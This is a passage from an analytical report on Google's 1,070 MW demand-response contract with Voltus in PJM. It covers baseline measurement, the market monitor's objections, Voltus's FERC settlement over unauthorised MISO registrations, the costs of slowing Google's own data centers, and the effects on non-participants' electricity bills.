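| Closed for the day | 550 kW | 550 kW | 450 kW | 0 |
| Quiet day, ignores the call | 800 kW | 800 kW | 200 kW | 0 |
| Unusually busy day, makes a partial cut | 1,300 kW | 1,000 kW | 0 | 300 kW |

When the workshop is closed, PJM's starting point is 450 kW too high, so the workshop appears to have cut more than the 400 kW it promised. At PJM's latest auction price and 90% accreditation, that promise earns about $42,700 a year before the aggregator's share. The money buys no cut in demand that day, because nobody switched anything off. The monitor gives a similar example of a shop that doesn't open on Sundays, and the January event fell on a Sunday. The last row shows that PJM's method can also deny credit for a real cut.

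PJM then adds up customers' reductions in a way that hides some failures. If a customer uses more than its peak load contribution, PJM records a reduction of zero instead of a negative number. In the monitor's example, two sites have each promised to cut 15 MW. One uses 5 MW less than its peak load contribution and the other uses 10 MW more. Together they use 5 MW more than their combined peak load contributions, so their net reduction is −17% of the 30 MW promised. PJM records +17% because it counts only the first site's 5 MW.

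PJM's starting point does make some sense for long-term planning. PJM has to secure enough capacity to cover the workshop's 1,000 kW, and it could secure 400 kW less if the workshop could be relied on to use no more than 600 kW in the worst hours, whatever the reason. But an operator facing a shortage that afternoon needs demand to fall from its current level. That level already reflects the closed workshop's low use, so calling on the workshop would not reduce demand any further. The monitor's measure is therefore the better test of whether a programme can replace a power plant.

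The two methods agreed in summer 2025, probably because customers use about as much power on a hot weekday as they did in the hours that set their peak load contribution. The methods can diverge widely in winter, when PJM expects most of its future shortages. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, customers were already using little power when PJM called on them to cut. PJM's rules treated them as having generally met their commitments, though the monitor found that they cut very little further. Some of the earlier scores above 90% may be partly due to the same method.

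Power plants had a very high level of outages during Winter Storm Elliott, so the storm isn't evidence that generators are dependable either. But demand response was further limited because customers were required to respond only during set hours, and PJM couldn't make full use of them.

The monitor asked aggregators what went wrong in January 2026. Some customers had chosen not to cut their power use, and many appeared "fundamentally unable" to do so in extreme cold. Because air conditioners are off in winter, Voltus will need electric heating, batteries or industrial customers to reduce demand then.

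#### Measuring homes

Small cuts by thousands of households are harder to verify than a single factory's cut. PJM requires aggregators to submit readings from homes whose meters record use at short intervals, and to use statistical sampling for homes without such meters. CPower, a rival of Voltus, complained to FERC that this favours utilities' own programmes, because the utilities hold the meter data. FERC denied the complaint because CPower had not shown the requirement to be unreasonable (FERC, 2026). The rule makes it harder for Voltus to enrol homes where the utility is slow to share data, but it should make the household cuts in Google's programme easier to trust.

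### The heat wave of July 2026

PJM called on demand response across its whole territory on 2 and 3 July 2026. PJM's preliminary estimate is that demand on 2 July would have reached 168,158 MW without the cuts, breaking the 2006 record. The highest load it actually served was 162,713 MW (Baker 2026, *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3*). S&P Global reported that some generators tripped offline at around 5 p.m., as demand neared its peak.

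PJM got through the day without running out of power, and demand response very likely helped, though it is less clear how much. S&P Global described 6,113 MW on 2 July and 5,037 MW on 3 July as PJM's preliminary estimates of the cuts in demand. Baker's presentation shows that these figures were the reductions aggregators had told PJM to expect, and the same kind of estimate proved too high in 2025. Aggregators had until mid-September to submit the meter data.

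The events were also long. On 2 July, PJM asked customers who need an hour or two of notice to start cutting power use at 1:30 p.m. and released them at 9:30 p.m. The next day it asked them to start at noon or 1 p.m. and continue until 9 p.m. A 12 kWh home battery can supply 3 kW for four hours but only 1.5 kW for eight, so Voltus would need twice as many homes to sustain the same cut for eight hours.

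Google's ban on diesel generators makes long events more likely for its participants. PJM puts customers whose generators may run only in a declared emergency into an "emergency" class, which it calls last. Everyone else, including participants in a programme without fossil-fuelled generators, is in the "pre-emergency" class, which it calls first. On 2 July, the pre-emergency class had to respond for up to eight hours, compared with at most three and a half for the emergency class.

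### The monitor's case against equal treatment

PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, objects to paying demand response the same as power plants. Its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) calls demand response "an inferior resource in the capacity market".

The monitor's most serious objection is that PJM's accreditation of demand response assumes customers will deliver everything they have sold, instead of using their actual record. As a rough correction, multiplying the current 90% rating by the 67% that customers delivered in summer 2025 gives 60%, about the same as the 59% rating of an ordinary gas turbine. Using the monitor's 58% for January 2026 gives 52%. These figures are crude, because PJM gives more weight to the riskiest hours and customers might improve. But they suggest that demand response is roughly as useful as a gas turbine and much less useful than a nuclear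 plant, which PJM rates similarly to demand response.

PJM counted 7,017 accredited megawatts of demand response in its July auction. If customers delivered only 67% of that, PJM would have about 2,300 MW less than it counted, and its shortfall for 2028/29 would grow from 6,831 MW to about 9,100 MW.

The monitor also objects that PJM requires little of demand response between emergencies. Power plants that sell capacity must offer their energy into the market each day, but demand response doesn't have to. Its sellers can set a price of up to $1,849 per MWh for cutting use when PJM calls, without showing that the cut costs them close to that much. A high price may be reasonable for a factory, where an hour of lost production can be worth far more than the electricity, but it is harder to justify for adjusting a thermostat.

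Paid cuts are also harder to target by location than power plants. A plant connects to the grid at a known point, but an aggregator's customers may be spread over a whole utility territory. PJM can call for cuts in a particular area, but it can't pick out the customers behind one overloaded substation. In May 2026, it called for about 710 MW of cuts around Baltimore and Washington and in Dominion's territory, and 110 MW around Columbus, Ohio, to deal with constraints on the power lines (PJM (2026)).

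The monitor would prefer to remove demand response from the supply side. Customers would lower their capacity charges by using less at the peak, and PJM would reduce its demand forecast to match. Nobody would need a baseline, because each customer would pay for what its meter recorded. This works well for a large factory, but a household generally can't use it, since its bill doesn't depend on how much it uses in the hours when PJM's demand is highest. The change would also leave Voltus with no accredited capacity to transfer to Google's utilities.

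#### What PJM and the aggregators have answered

PJM has accepted some of the criticism. From 2027/28, participants must be available to cut demand around the clock, which removes the limit on hours that hampered PJM during Elliott. The monitor thinks the higher rating that came with this change made matters worse, because a longer obligation doesn't prove that participants will meet it. The evidence from January 2026 favors the monitor's view.

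PJM also tightened its checks before the 2027/28 auction. It told aggregators that had delivered less than 85% of the cuts it called for in summer 2025 to show that their customers would do better or to reduce their offers. In PJM's example, an aggregator has 100 MW in one area, PJM called on 50 MW of it, and customers delivered 75% of that. The aggregator must cut its offer by 12.5 MW, but it can still offer the full 50 MW that PJM didn't call. Aggregators could also avoid a reduction by providing evidence such as a changed contract, new controls or a customer's written assurance, though an assurance is much weaker evidence than a metered cut.

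Aggregators and their trade groups have mostly replied by citing how much they deliver. CPower said its customers provided 38 GWh of relief across the United States in the first nine months of 2025, more than twice its total for 2024. Enel North America (2026), another aggregator, reported more than 2,200 MW across nine regions during the 2026 heat wave. These totals show that demand response is real and growing, but PJM's planners need to know what share of the promised cuts arrived, which the totals don't measure.

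### More revenue and weak penalties

Demand response revenue rose 240%, from $153.7 million in 2024 to $523.6 million in 2025, mainly because of higher capacity prices, according to the monitor's annual report. Emergency demand response brought in $460.3 million of the 2025 total. The auction price rose more than ninefold in June 2025, so sellers could earn several times as much without signing up more customers.

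Besides capacity payments, customers can earn money for the energy they don't use during an event. PJM paid about $58 million for the June and July events in 2025, or roughly $1,100 per MWh. Market prices averaged $564 per MWh during the June events and $197 during those in July. At $1,100 per MWh, a home that cuts its use by 1 kW for 40 hours would generate $44 before Voltus took a share, on top of the $53 to $75 it might earn from capacity. Google and Voltus haven't said who would keep this payment.

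Sellers who failed to deliver that summer paid no penalty. PJM fines capacity sellers only for failures during what it calls a performance assessment interval. At the time of Winter Storm Elliott, calling on demand response automatically started such an interval. PJM (2025) explained that, under rules that took effect in 2024/25, it can require customers to cut power use without starting one. An aggregator whose customers ignored a call could also choose to have PJM judge it on a scheduled test instead of on their response to the call.

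From June 2028, under rules FERC (2026) approved, aggregators that cut less than they promised will pay a new charge, and those that cut more will share the proceeds. If customers as a group fall short, any money left over goes to the load-serving entities that pay for capacity. The monitor supports the principle but thinks PJM set the charge too low, at half the rate that applies in a performance assessment interval. It warns that a customer could ignore every call, pay the charges and still make a profit. PJM will keep its existing way of measuring cuts, so the closed workshop would earn a bonus.

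Under the monitor's simpler alternative, PJM would withhold capacity payments in proportion to the measured shortfall until the customer delivered in an event or passed a test. That would give sellers a better incentive if PJM measured the shortfall correctly.

Google's first 100 MW should start operating in 2027, before the new charges apply. The contract may include its own penalties, but neither company has published any.

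### Voltus's settlement over MISO

Voltus sold cuts in demand in MISO, the Midwest grid, that its customers hadn't agreed to make. It accepted these facts in a settlement that FERC approved on 6 January 2025, though Voltus and its former chief executive, Gregg Dixon, neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2025) covers October 2016 to June 2020.

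Voltus registered businesses in MISO's capacity market without their knowledge, and registered others for larger cuts than they had agreed to. Much of the customer data it needed to do this came from the website of Ameren Illinois, a utility. In 2017 Dixon and an employee developed a program called Scranta, which tried tens of millions of possible account numbers on the site. When a number matched a real customer, the program collected the account data Voltus needed for a registration.

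One company told Voltus in December 2017 that its facilities "cannot reduce power at all". Voltus had already sold capacity from those facilities without the company's consent, and sold more for the following year. Another plant had closed permanently months before Voltus registered it for 2020/21. Voltus also registered 144 businesses, none of which knew they were taking part, as a single 146 MW resource. It submitted mock tests indicating that virtually all of them could shut down completely. Voltus replaced 70% of the 146 MW before the year began.

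In 2017/18, 96% of the capacity Voltus sold in MISO had no matching agreement from a customer. The share fell to 29% by 2020/21, but the unmatched capacity stayed above 200 MW throughout. The 2017/18 share was high partly because the auction price came in lower than expected. Voltus had contracts with many of those customers, but after the auction all but one of them no longer wanted to take part. Voltus kept the payments and didn't tell MISO that the customers had withdrawn.

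Voltus said it had expected to replace the missing customers with new ones before each year began, and that aggregators commonly sell cuts they expect future customers to provide. A MISO employee had also told the company that it didn't need to provide evidence of its contracts when registering customers. These points help explain the early registrations, but they don't excuse selling cuts from businesses that had already refused.

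FERC's enforcement staff concluded that Dixon had engaged in a fraudulent scheme. They made a narrower finding against Voltus, that it had broken MISO's rules by registering and selling resources it had no right to control. Voltus agreed to repay $7.08 million to MISO and pay a civil penalty of $10.92 million, in instalments until January 2029. Dixon agreed to pay $1 million, leave the board and never work for Voltus again.

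At least two companies besides Voltus have faced penalties in cases involving demand response in MISO. The steelmaker Big River Steel agreed in 2023 to a $6 million penalty and repaid $15.9 million (FERC). The industrial gas company Linde agreed in 2024 to a $10.5 million penalty and repaid $48.5 million (FERC).

#### What has changed since

Voltus said that it stopped selling capacity without contracts in 2020, before the investigation began. Its wholesale market teams now report to its finance or operations chief, and it must send compliance reports to FERC for at least two years. Since October 2021, MISO has required aggregators to upload the signature pages of their customer contracts. FERC has also accepted stricter rules for testing whether customers in MISO can cut their use, according to Troutman Energy Report.

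FERC did not examine Voltus's conduct in MISO after June 2020, and the settlement contains no finding about PJM, so it is not evidence that the Google contract relies on invented customers. Selling capacity before recruiting the customers is also normal in PJM, where auctions take place years ahead. A company officer must certify that the company reasonably expects to deliver every megawatt through registered customers. Google knows that Voltus still has to recruit customers for most of the gigawatt, whereas MISO didn't know that some of Voltus's customers had never agreed to take part.

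The settlement shows how an aggregator can get into trouble when it promises more than it can recruit, and Voltus has now promised Google 1,070 MW within three or four years. The long contract should help with one cause of the trouble in MISO, where nearly all of Voltus's customers lost interest after one low auction price. A multiyear price guarantee from Google would protect participants from low auction prices if Voltus passes it on. But it gives them little reason to cut power on a particular hot afternoon if they get paid either way. Google could deal with this by tying its payments to metered cuts and having someone other than Voltus check the customer contracts, but the published terms mention neither.

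## Why Google pays others as well as slowing its own data centers

Google would depend less on Voltus's customers if its own data centers used less power when the grid ran short. The criticisms in Network World and Planetizen both raise the question of why homes should cut their power use instead of the data centers. Some of Google's data centers already cut theirs. According to St. John's *Google's new plan to keep its data centers from stressing the grid*, a 2024 Department of Energy report found no American examples other than Google's of data centers adjusting their operation to grid conditions.

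### How Google slows a data center

*Supporting power grids with demand response at Google data centers* (Mehra and Hasegawa, 2023) describes how Google slows its own data centers. When a utility or grid operator warns of a likely shortage, Google's planning software calculates how much non-urgent computing certain data centers should hold back each hour. Google either delays that work until the event is over or moves it to a data center on another grid, while services such as Search and Maps run as usual. Google cut power use this way from 5 p.m. to 9 p.m. each day in five European countries during the gas shortage of winter 2022–23, and at peak hours in Taiwan over two summers.

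At first, Google delayed only tasks such as processing YouTube videos. It then extended the method to machine learning, the computing behind its AI models. Latitude Media reported that Google worked with the Omaha Public Power District, a Nebraska utility, to reduce demand during three grid emergencies in 2024. The report did not include the size of the cuts.

In August 2025 Google signed contracts with two utilities to use the method. The agreement with the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) covers existing data centers north of Nashville and in northern Alabama. Michael Terrell, Google's head of advanced energy, told St. John that Google needed to grow there and TVA couldn't supply the extra power in the short term. A TVA spokesman said the utility would still need new generation (Plautz, 2025, *How data centers can learn to turn off and help the grid*).

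The other agreement, with Indiana Michigan Power, covers the Fort Wayne data center for which Google is also transferring capacity from renewable projects. The utility expects the cuts in power use to let it avoid investing in new generation. The public filings leave out how much power Google will give up, for how long, and what it will receive in return.

Google later signed similar contracts with Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy in Michigan. On 19 March 2026, it announced that its contracts with the five utilities totaled 1 GW (Terrell, 2026, *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*). Of the five, only Indiana Michigan Power is in PJM. Google hasn't broken down the total by utility, so PJM's share is unknown, but most of the gigawatt probably helps other grids. The Voltus contract therefore adds to Google's flexibility in a region where Google has publicly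 promised little of its own.

In September 2026 Google, Nvidia and the start-up Emerald AI, whose software adjusts data centers' power use, launched the AI Energy Management Alliance. Parker (2026) reports in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* that the alliance wants utilities and data centers to agree on obligations to cut power before a site connects, and wants faster connections for companies that make verifiable commitments. The companies must also persuade a sceptical public. Stan (2026) reports in *Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres* that 84% of Americans worry data centers will raise their power bills. The launch announcement contains no commitment in megawatts, so for now the alliance adds nothing measurable in PJM.

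### The cost of idle chips

Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of data center energy, told Utility Dive in June 2026 that paying other electricity customers to shift their use is often faster and more cost-effective than slowing its data centers. She said this is because a data center can hold "billions and billions of dollars of hardware" that is useful to customers only while it runs. She accepted that some AI training could be flexible.

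Published figures allow a rough test of the cost argument. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) value an hour on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at its rental price of $2.40. They estimate that a data center with 100,000 of these chips needs about 131 MW, including cooling.

100,000 chips ÷ 131 MW = about 763 chips per MW

763 chips × $2.40 = about $1,830 per MW for each idle hour

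Paying others costs about the same no matter how often PJM asks them to cut power. At the latest auction price, a megawatt of promised cuts is worth about $106,800 a year, and the homes or factories supplying it might share $53,000 to $75,000 of that.

The cheaper option therefore depends on how many hours of cuts the grid needs. In summer 2025, PJM called on customers across its whole territory to cut power for about 13 hours, and on those around Baltimore for about 39. The table shows the annual cost per megawatt of each option, using the range of chip values that Newkirk and colleagues tested.

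| Hours of cuts a year | Idle chips at $1 an hour | Idle chips at $2.40 | Idle chips at $4 | Paying others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | $9,900 | $23,800 | $39,700 | $106,800 |
| 39 | $29,800 | $71,500 | $119,100 | $106,800 |
| 100 | $76,300 | $183,200 | $305,300 | $106,800 |
| 200 | $152,700 | $366,400 | $610,700 | $106,800 |

At the rental price, idling its own chips would cost Google less than paying others in any year with fewer than about 58 hours of cuts. PJM asked for fewer hours than that in summer 2025, even around Baltimore. The break-even point would be higher if Google pays Voltus more than the auction price, which seems likely. These numbers weaken Corio's cost argument.

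The rental price may understate what computing is worth to Google, though. Newkirk and colleagues treat it as a minimum, since a company that valued its computing at less could rent out the chips. They think training the most advanced models is probably worth substantially more. Google also relies heavily on chips of its own design, which may earn more or less per megawatt than an H100. At 39 hours a year, paying others would be cheaper only if an hour on each chip were worth at least about $3.60.

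Two other things make Google's own cuts less disruptive. First, a chip can save power without stopping completely. In a simulation in *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (2026), a chip limited to 46% of its rated power took only about 1.2 times as long to answer a user's request. Training benefited much less, because it already used the chips at their full limit. Second, spare chips can finish delayed work later that night, although if every chip is always busy, the lost computing time can't be made up.

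#### Limits on what a data center can cut

Terrell told St. John that Google can't curtail some of its loads, and Latitude Media gave the examples of Search, Maps, and cloud services for essential industries such as healthcare. Operators have long designed data centers to run without interruption, and they may owe customers compensation when service falls below the promised standard.

Trials suggest that data centers can realistically cut part of their power use. At an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Emerald AI's software reduced power use by 25% for three hours. *Shift or curtail?* (Khanal, Roh and colleagues, 2026) cites field experiments with reductions of 10% to 40% lasting hours. But a 100 MW data center that could cut a quarter of its load would still need capacity for the other 75 MW, and PJM's events in July 2026 lasted about eight hours, longer than the Phoenix trial. These limits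 are a better reason than cost for Google to pay other customers as well.

#### The value of connecting sooner

Corio's claim about speed involves much larger sums. A megawatt of chips that waits a year for a grid connection loses about $16 million of computing at the rental price, some 150 times the annual cost of paying others to cut a megawatt. If the payments got the data center running five weeks sooner, Google would recover the cost of paying the auction price for 14 years, through 2040. This assumes that the chips would otherwise sit unused, but Google might install some of them elsewhere.

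The value of speed also gives Google a reason to cut its own load. Google doesn't have to recruit anyone before promising a utility that a new data center will slow down, while Voltus needs three or four years to assemble its gigawatt. Tyler Norris, then a researcher at Duke University, told St. John that utilities could connect flexible data centers sooner by using spare capacity on the existing grid. Speed therefore explains why Google would want both kinds of capacity, but not why it would prefer to get it from others.

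### How much new load the grid could take

Norris led the best-known estimate of that spare capacity, *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025). The team took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas, including PJM, and treated each area's highest summer and winter demand as the most it could serve. They then added a constant new load and calculated how often it would have to cut back to keep total demand below those peaks.

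| Share of the new load's yearly energy it gives up | New load PJM could take | New load in all 22 areas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 13.3 GW | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 17.8 GW | 98 GW |
| 1% | 23.6 GW | 126 GW |

PJM had the most room of any area. The 17.8 GW in the middle row is about 17 times the size of the October deal with Voltus, and about a quarter of the 70 GW that PJM estimates data centers could add by 2038.

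In the study's 0.5% case, the new load cuts its power use during an average of 177 hours a year across the 22 areas. Most of the cuts are partial. The load keeps at least half its power in 88% of those hours, and a typical cut lasts about two hours. Plautz described this case as cutting demand for less than 44 hours a year, but 44 hours, which is 0.5% of the 8,760 hours in a year, would be the total if the load switched off completely each time.

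The study leaves out how much power lines can carry and how quickly power plants can start or change their output. Norris and colleagues warned that it doesn't give an accurate estimate of how much load a grid can add. They also pointed out that it ignores the reserves that grids hold above their historical peaks, which would leave room for more load.

Those reserves are less reassuring in PJM now that its capacity auctions are falling short of the target. If PJM's new data centers run at full power through the peak, they will also use up room on the grid that the study set aside for flexible ones.

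#### Moving work within PJM

Khanal and colleagues, a group led by Johns Hopkins University, object that the Duke method doesn't show where on the grid flexibility is needed. They modelled which power plants, batteries and lines PJM would need in 2028 under different assumptions about data centers. In their realistic case, 30% of data center load has to run immediately, 50% can wait or move, and 20% can be interrupted within limits. That flexibility lowers the system's total annual cost by about 6% and avoids 4.4 GW of new gas plants, compared with data centers that never adjust.

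Most of the benefit comes from moving computing out of Virginia, Pennsylvania and New Jersey to northern Illinois. Delaying computing adds very little. In the model's 2038 case, shortening the time allowed to catch up on delayed work from 24 hours to four changes the cost by less than 0.02%.

Khanal and colleagues cite a field demonstration that moved part of a live AI workload from Virginia to Illinois during a winter peak, with almost no effect on how quickly users got responses. Voltus's customers, such as households, can't move their power use elsewhere. But northern Illinois is also in PJM, so moving work there relieves Virginia without reducing PJM's total demand. When the whole region is short of power, Google would have to send the work to another grid or postpone it.

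#### The worst hour of the year

Johnson, Blanford and Bistline posed a more direct challenge in November 2026 with *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*. Two of the three work at the Electric Power Research Institute, a research organisation funded largely by utilities. Their model divides the country into 16 regions and keeps power plants and batteries at 2024 levels. Its estimate of how much energy new loads would give up is very close to the Duke study's. With 50 GW of new load in the most suitable places, the cuts come to less than 0.1% of the year's energy.

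In 14 of the 16 regions, however, the new load has to give up more than 90% of its power in at least one hour. This is compatible with the Duke finding that most cuts are shallow, because a region might need such a severe cut for only a couple of hours a year. But a data center that can cut only 25% could not cut enough in those hours. Johnson and colleagues conclude that it would have to disconnect or have enough equipment on site to replace nearly all its grid power.

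Flexible operation helps less in the places where companies plan to build data centers. The alliance Google co-founded says it could make room for roughly 100 GW on the existing US grid. Johnson and colleagues put the usable amount at about half that in ideal locations, and less in the planned ones. In their South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, the data centers projected for 2030 would have to cut back during more than 550 hours a year if nobody added capacity. The region's boundaries don't match PJM's, so the figure doesn't apply to PJM as a whole.

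The cost comparison changes in a region like that. The Virginia cuts would total about 2% of the data centers' yearly energy, equal to 175 hours of complete shutdown. At $1,830 per megawatt for each hour, idle chips would cost about $321,000 per megawatt, three times as much as paying others. Corio's argument would then be right, at least until homes and factories demanded more money for hundreds of hours of cuts.

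Johnson and colleagues didn't include paid cuts by other customers in their model. In a regional shortage, those cuts could cover part of the reduction that a data center can't make itself. Google would probably do best to slow its own machine learning as far as it can and pay other customers to make the rest of the cuts. It hasn't said whether its PJM data centers will cut back during the same events as Voltus's customers.

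### Who should give way

Supporters of the contract see it as a voluntary trade. Dana Guernsey of Voltus said it turns data center growth into "direct economic benefits for businesses and homes", Stan reported. Severin Borenstein, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, who chairs the board of California's grid operator, made a broader case for demand flexibility in 2025, telling Plautz that the country was "vastly underutilizing" it and that plenty was easy to get.

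The argument for paying others is that people value electricity differently at different times. Someone at work loses almost nothing when their empty house warms by 3 degrees. Andrew Williamson of Indiana Michigan Power told Plautz that a factory can move production to another time, whereas people expect internet services around the clock. If Google values a megawatt more than the factory does, both gain when Google pays the factory to give it up. A rule that made Google cut its own use first would leave both worse off.

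Others think the companies creating new demand should bear more of the burden. PJM's market monitor wants data centers that don't bring their own new generation to accept cuts first. Norris told St. John that regulators and utilities must start requiring some flexibility from data centers that want to connect, though he called Google's 2025 agreements "a really big deal". Ben Inskeep of the Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana consumer group, planned to intervene in the Fort Wayne case to seek more transparency and "a fair deal for Hoosier ratepayers".

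None of these three arguments depends on household income, but income raises the strongest objection to calling the trade free. A family struggling with its bills is more likely to accept $75 a year than a rich one, even if both dislike a hot bedroom equally. The result could be unfair even though every participant agreed, because a wealthy company could buy its way out of a shortage it helped cause while the discomfort fell mainly on people who can't afford to refuse.

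It is uncertain whether this will happen in PJM. Poorer households often lack the necessary equipment, so the programme may exclude them more often than it exploits them. People with batteries could also earn about three times as much as people with only a thermostat, while keeping their air conditioning running. Most of the gigawatt will probably come from businesses, which can judge the cost of a lost hour of production better than a family can judge the effects of a future heat wave.

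Critics are partly right that Google is buying relief from a problem it helped cause. PJM attributes its shortage mainly to data centers, and Google is one of the companies building them. But air conditioning is a major reason demand peaks in summer, and households also use the services that data centers provide. Google's share of responsibility is a reason for it to pay, which it is doing, but doesn't settle whether it should also have to slow its own computers.

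Slowing its own data centers would cost Google little in a year like 2025. If a 100 MW data center cut a quarter of its load for the 13 hours when PJM called for cuts across its whole territory, it would lose computing worth about $600,000 at the rental price, or 0.04% of a year's output. This would answer much of the complaint that only other people have to cut back, and it would give PJM more relief if Google made these cuts in addition to the ones it buys from Voltus.

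The argument for a voluntary trade also depends on a household losing only the payment if it refuses. A family that turns Voltus down keeps control of its thermostat but still pays for PJM's capacity through its electricity bill.

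## The bills of people who do not take part, and PJM's rejected rule

Cooter wrote in Network World that data center demand is raising prices, and that strain on local networks adds to utilities' capital costs, which existing customers then pay. In Voltus's June announcement, Guernsey spoke of "helping our customers save money", which refers only to the people Voltus pays. For people who do not take part, Google's Michael Terrell promised a "more reliable, affordable electricity future for local communities" but gave no figure for savings.

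### What data centers add to the cost of capacity

PJM's market monitor attributes $6.3 billion (38.2%) of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction to data centers. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion (46.2%) to them, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). The estimate compares each auction's result with what it would have been if PJM's forecast had included no data centers.

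Much of that load doesn't exist yet. The table shows how many megawatts of data center load PJM included in its forecast for each auction, and how much of that was growth beyond the load already in its demand records.

| Delivery year | All data centers in the forecast | Growth beyond existing load |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7,927 MW | 4,654 MW |
| 2026/27 | 11,993 MW | 7,892 MW |
| 2027/28 | 17,071 MW | 13,018 MW |
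| 2028/29 | 21,470 MW | 16,436 MW |

Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion the monitor attributed to data centers in the 2027/28 auction came from data centers that had not been built yet. Households may therefore be paying for some that never open.

Data centers pay capacity charges too, so other customers don't bear the whole $6.3 billion. Data centers make up about 13% of the forecast peak for 2028/29. If all of them were running, they would pay roughly $2.1 billion of the $16.4 billion, leaving other customers about $4.2 billion of the monitor's $6.3 billion. If many open late, more of the cost shifts to other customers. PJM cautions that the $16.4 billion isn't the total cost to customers, since utilities that own plants or hold private contracts are partly shielded from the auction price. The price cap, however, keeps the monitor's estimate down. PJM's simulation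 without the cap added $13.3 billion to the total, and data centers would presumably have accounted for most of that.

For the first half of 2026, the monitor put the cost of wholesale power at $114.50 per MWh, of which $11.11 came from data centers' effect on capacity prices. A home that uses 10,500 kWh a year would pay about $117 a year for that effect, or nearly $10 a month, if its utility passed on the full amount. Utility Dive (2026) reported a later figure of $10.48 per MWh for January to July, or about $110 a year for the same home.

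Cooter is right about prices, but data centers don't explain the whole increase. Wholesale power cost $38.34 more per MWh in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Energy accounted for $23.47 of the rise and capacity for $13.22. Energy was especially expensive in January, at $155 per MWh, compared with $48 in June. The monitor's estimate of $11.11 leaves out whatever data centers add to energy prices, so it probably understates their total effect.

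Outside PJM, the evidence is weaker. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, argues that several causes interact and that rates have risen sharply in places where demand fell. It cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study with similar results, except in the PJM region.

Cooter's point about local networks is harder to test. PJM's transmission costs rose only 5.6% per MWh over the same period, but that figure excludes the local lines that utilities build to reach homes and businesses. The cost of new lines can also take years to show up in rates. Consumer advocates from five states complained in July that a federal order on large loads didn't settle who pays for network upgrades, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026). The published terms of the Voltus contract don't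 cover those costs either.

### How the deal could change a bill

Google's contract could raise or lower the bills of households that do not take part. New capacity makes PJM's shortage smaller and, once the shortage is gone, lowers the auction price. New data centers do the opposite, and Voltus advertises its product as a way to connect data centers sooner.

To compare the two, the capacity and the load have to be in the same units. PJM's reserve target of 20% applies to nominal megawatts. In accredited megawatts, which already allow for breakdowns and bad weather, PJM needed 0.9401 MW for each megawatt of forecast peak in the July auction:

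1,070 MW of new load × 0.9401 = about 1,006 MW of accredited capacity

If Voltus's 1,070 MW is accredited capacity, it covers a 1,070 MW data center load with 64 MW to spare. If the figure is nominal, PJM would have counted only 974 MW of it at that auction's 91% rating, 32 MW less than the load requires. Either way, the capacity roughly offsets an equal amount of load.

The table adds three versions of the deal to the July auction, assuming accredited capacity. The last column is for a different auction, with enough supply for the price to move below the cap. It uses two invented numbers: a home responsible for 3 kW of accredited capacity, and a price that changes by $30 per megawatt-day for each 1,000 MW added or removed.

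| Case | New capacity | New load | PJM's shortfall in July | Change in the home's yearly bill if the price can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 6,831 MW | none |
| Capacity only | 1,070 MW | 0 | 5,761 MW | $35 less |
| Equal amounts | 1,070 MW | 1,070 MW | 6,767 MW | $2 less |
| Twice as much load | 1,070 MW | 2,140 MW | 7,773 MW | $31 more |

The real change could be much larger. Between 2024/25 and 2025/26, PJM's reserve fell by only about two percentage points and the price rose by $241, although PJM also changed how it counts capacity that year.

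#### While the price stays at the cap

In the July auction, the price would have been at the $325 cap in all four cases. Even the capacity-only case leaves PJM thousands of megawatts short, so it couldn't have lowered the price, and more load couldn't have raised it above the cap. A new data center might even have lowered other customers' capacity charges slightly, by paying part of a total that couldn't grow.

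That would be bad for households, because the same power plants would have to serve more demand. PJM calculates that the July auction cost about $0.8 billion less than it would have if PJM had bought all the capacity it needed. Customers saved that money but face a higher risk of outages. Under these conditions, the Voltus deal's benefit to people who do not take part is a slightly lower risk of outages, and that benefit disappears if Google adds much more load than capacity.

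The cap also covers the December 2026 auction for 2029/30. If that auction also falls short, the deal is unlikely to lower anyone's capacity price before June 2030.

#### Which case is realistic

The effect on the bills of people who do not take part depends on what Google would have done without Voltus. If Google would have built the same data centers anyway, or if PJM's forecast already includes them, they affect prices with or without the contract, and the new capacity benefits everyone. This is the capacity-only case. If the contract lets Google connect data centers that would otherwise have waited or gone to another grid, the benefit shrinks to almost nothing.

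Google hasn't linked the gigawatt to particular data centers, so outsiders can't tell which of these applies. It is probably a mixture. The companies promote flexible capacity as a way to speed up connection, which suggests at least some extra load.

Voltus expects to take three or four years to assemble the full amount. A large data center that opened in 2028 could draw its full load before Voltus had signed up half the customers needed to match it, and no published term requires the data center to wait.

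#### Energy costs

Even with matching capacity, a constant load of 1,070 MW would raise PJM's total energy use by about 1.2%. PJM would have to run more expensive plants in some hours, which would raise the energy price for all customers.

Nobody has published an estimate of that effect for this contract. At early 2026 prices, a home using 10,500 kWh a year would pay about $760 for wholesale energy. A 1% increase would cost it nearly $8 a year, more than the $2 it gains in the case of equal capacity and load.

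### Whether the capacity is new

All of these cases assume that the 1,070 MW didn't exist before. Guernsey told St. John that the gigawatt comes on top of what Voltus already bids into PJM's capacity market. That would still be true if Voltus recruited every customer from rival aggregators or utility programmes, in which case PJM would gain nothing.

Suppose a factory has sold a 500 kW cut in its power use through a rival of Voltus for years, then moves to Voltus because Google pays more. The factory still makes the same cut, but PJM now counts it towards a new data center's needs instead of the reserve shared by all its customers. The factory earns more and Google can show its utility 500 kW of capacity, but PJM's other customers have 500 kW less in reserve.

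The next table again has capacity equal to load, but varies the share of capacity that comes from customers already in another PJM programme.

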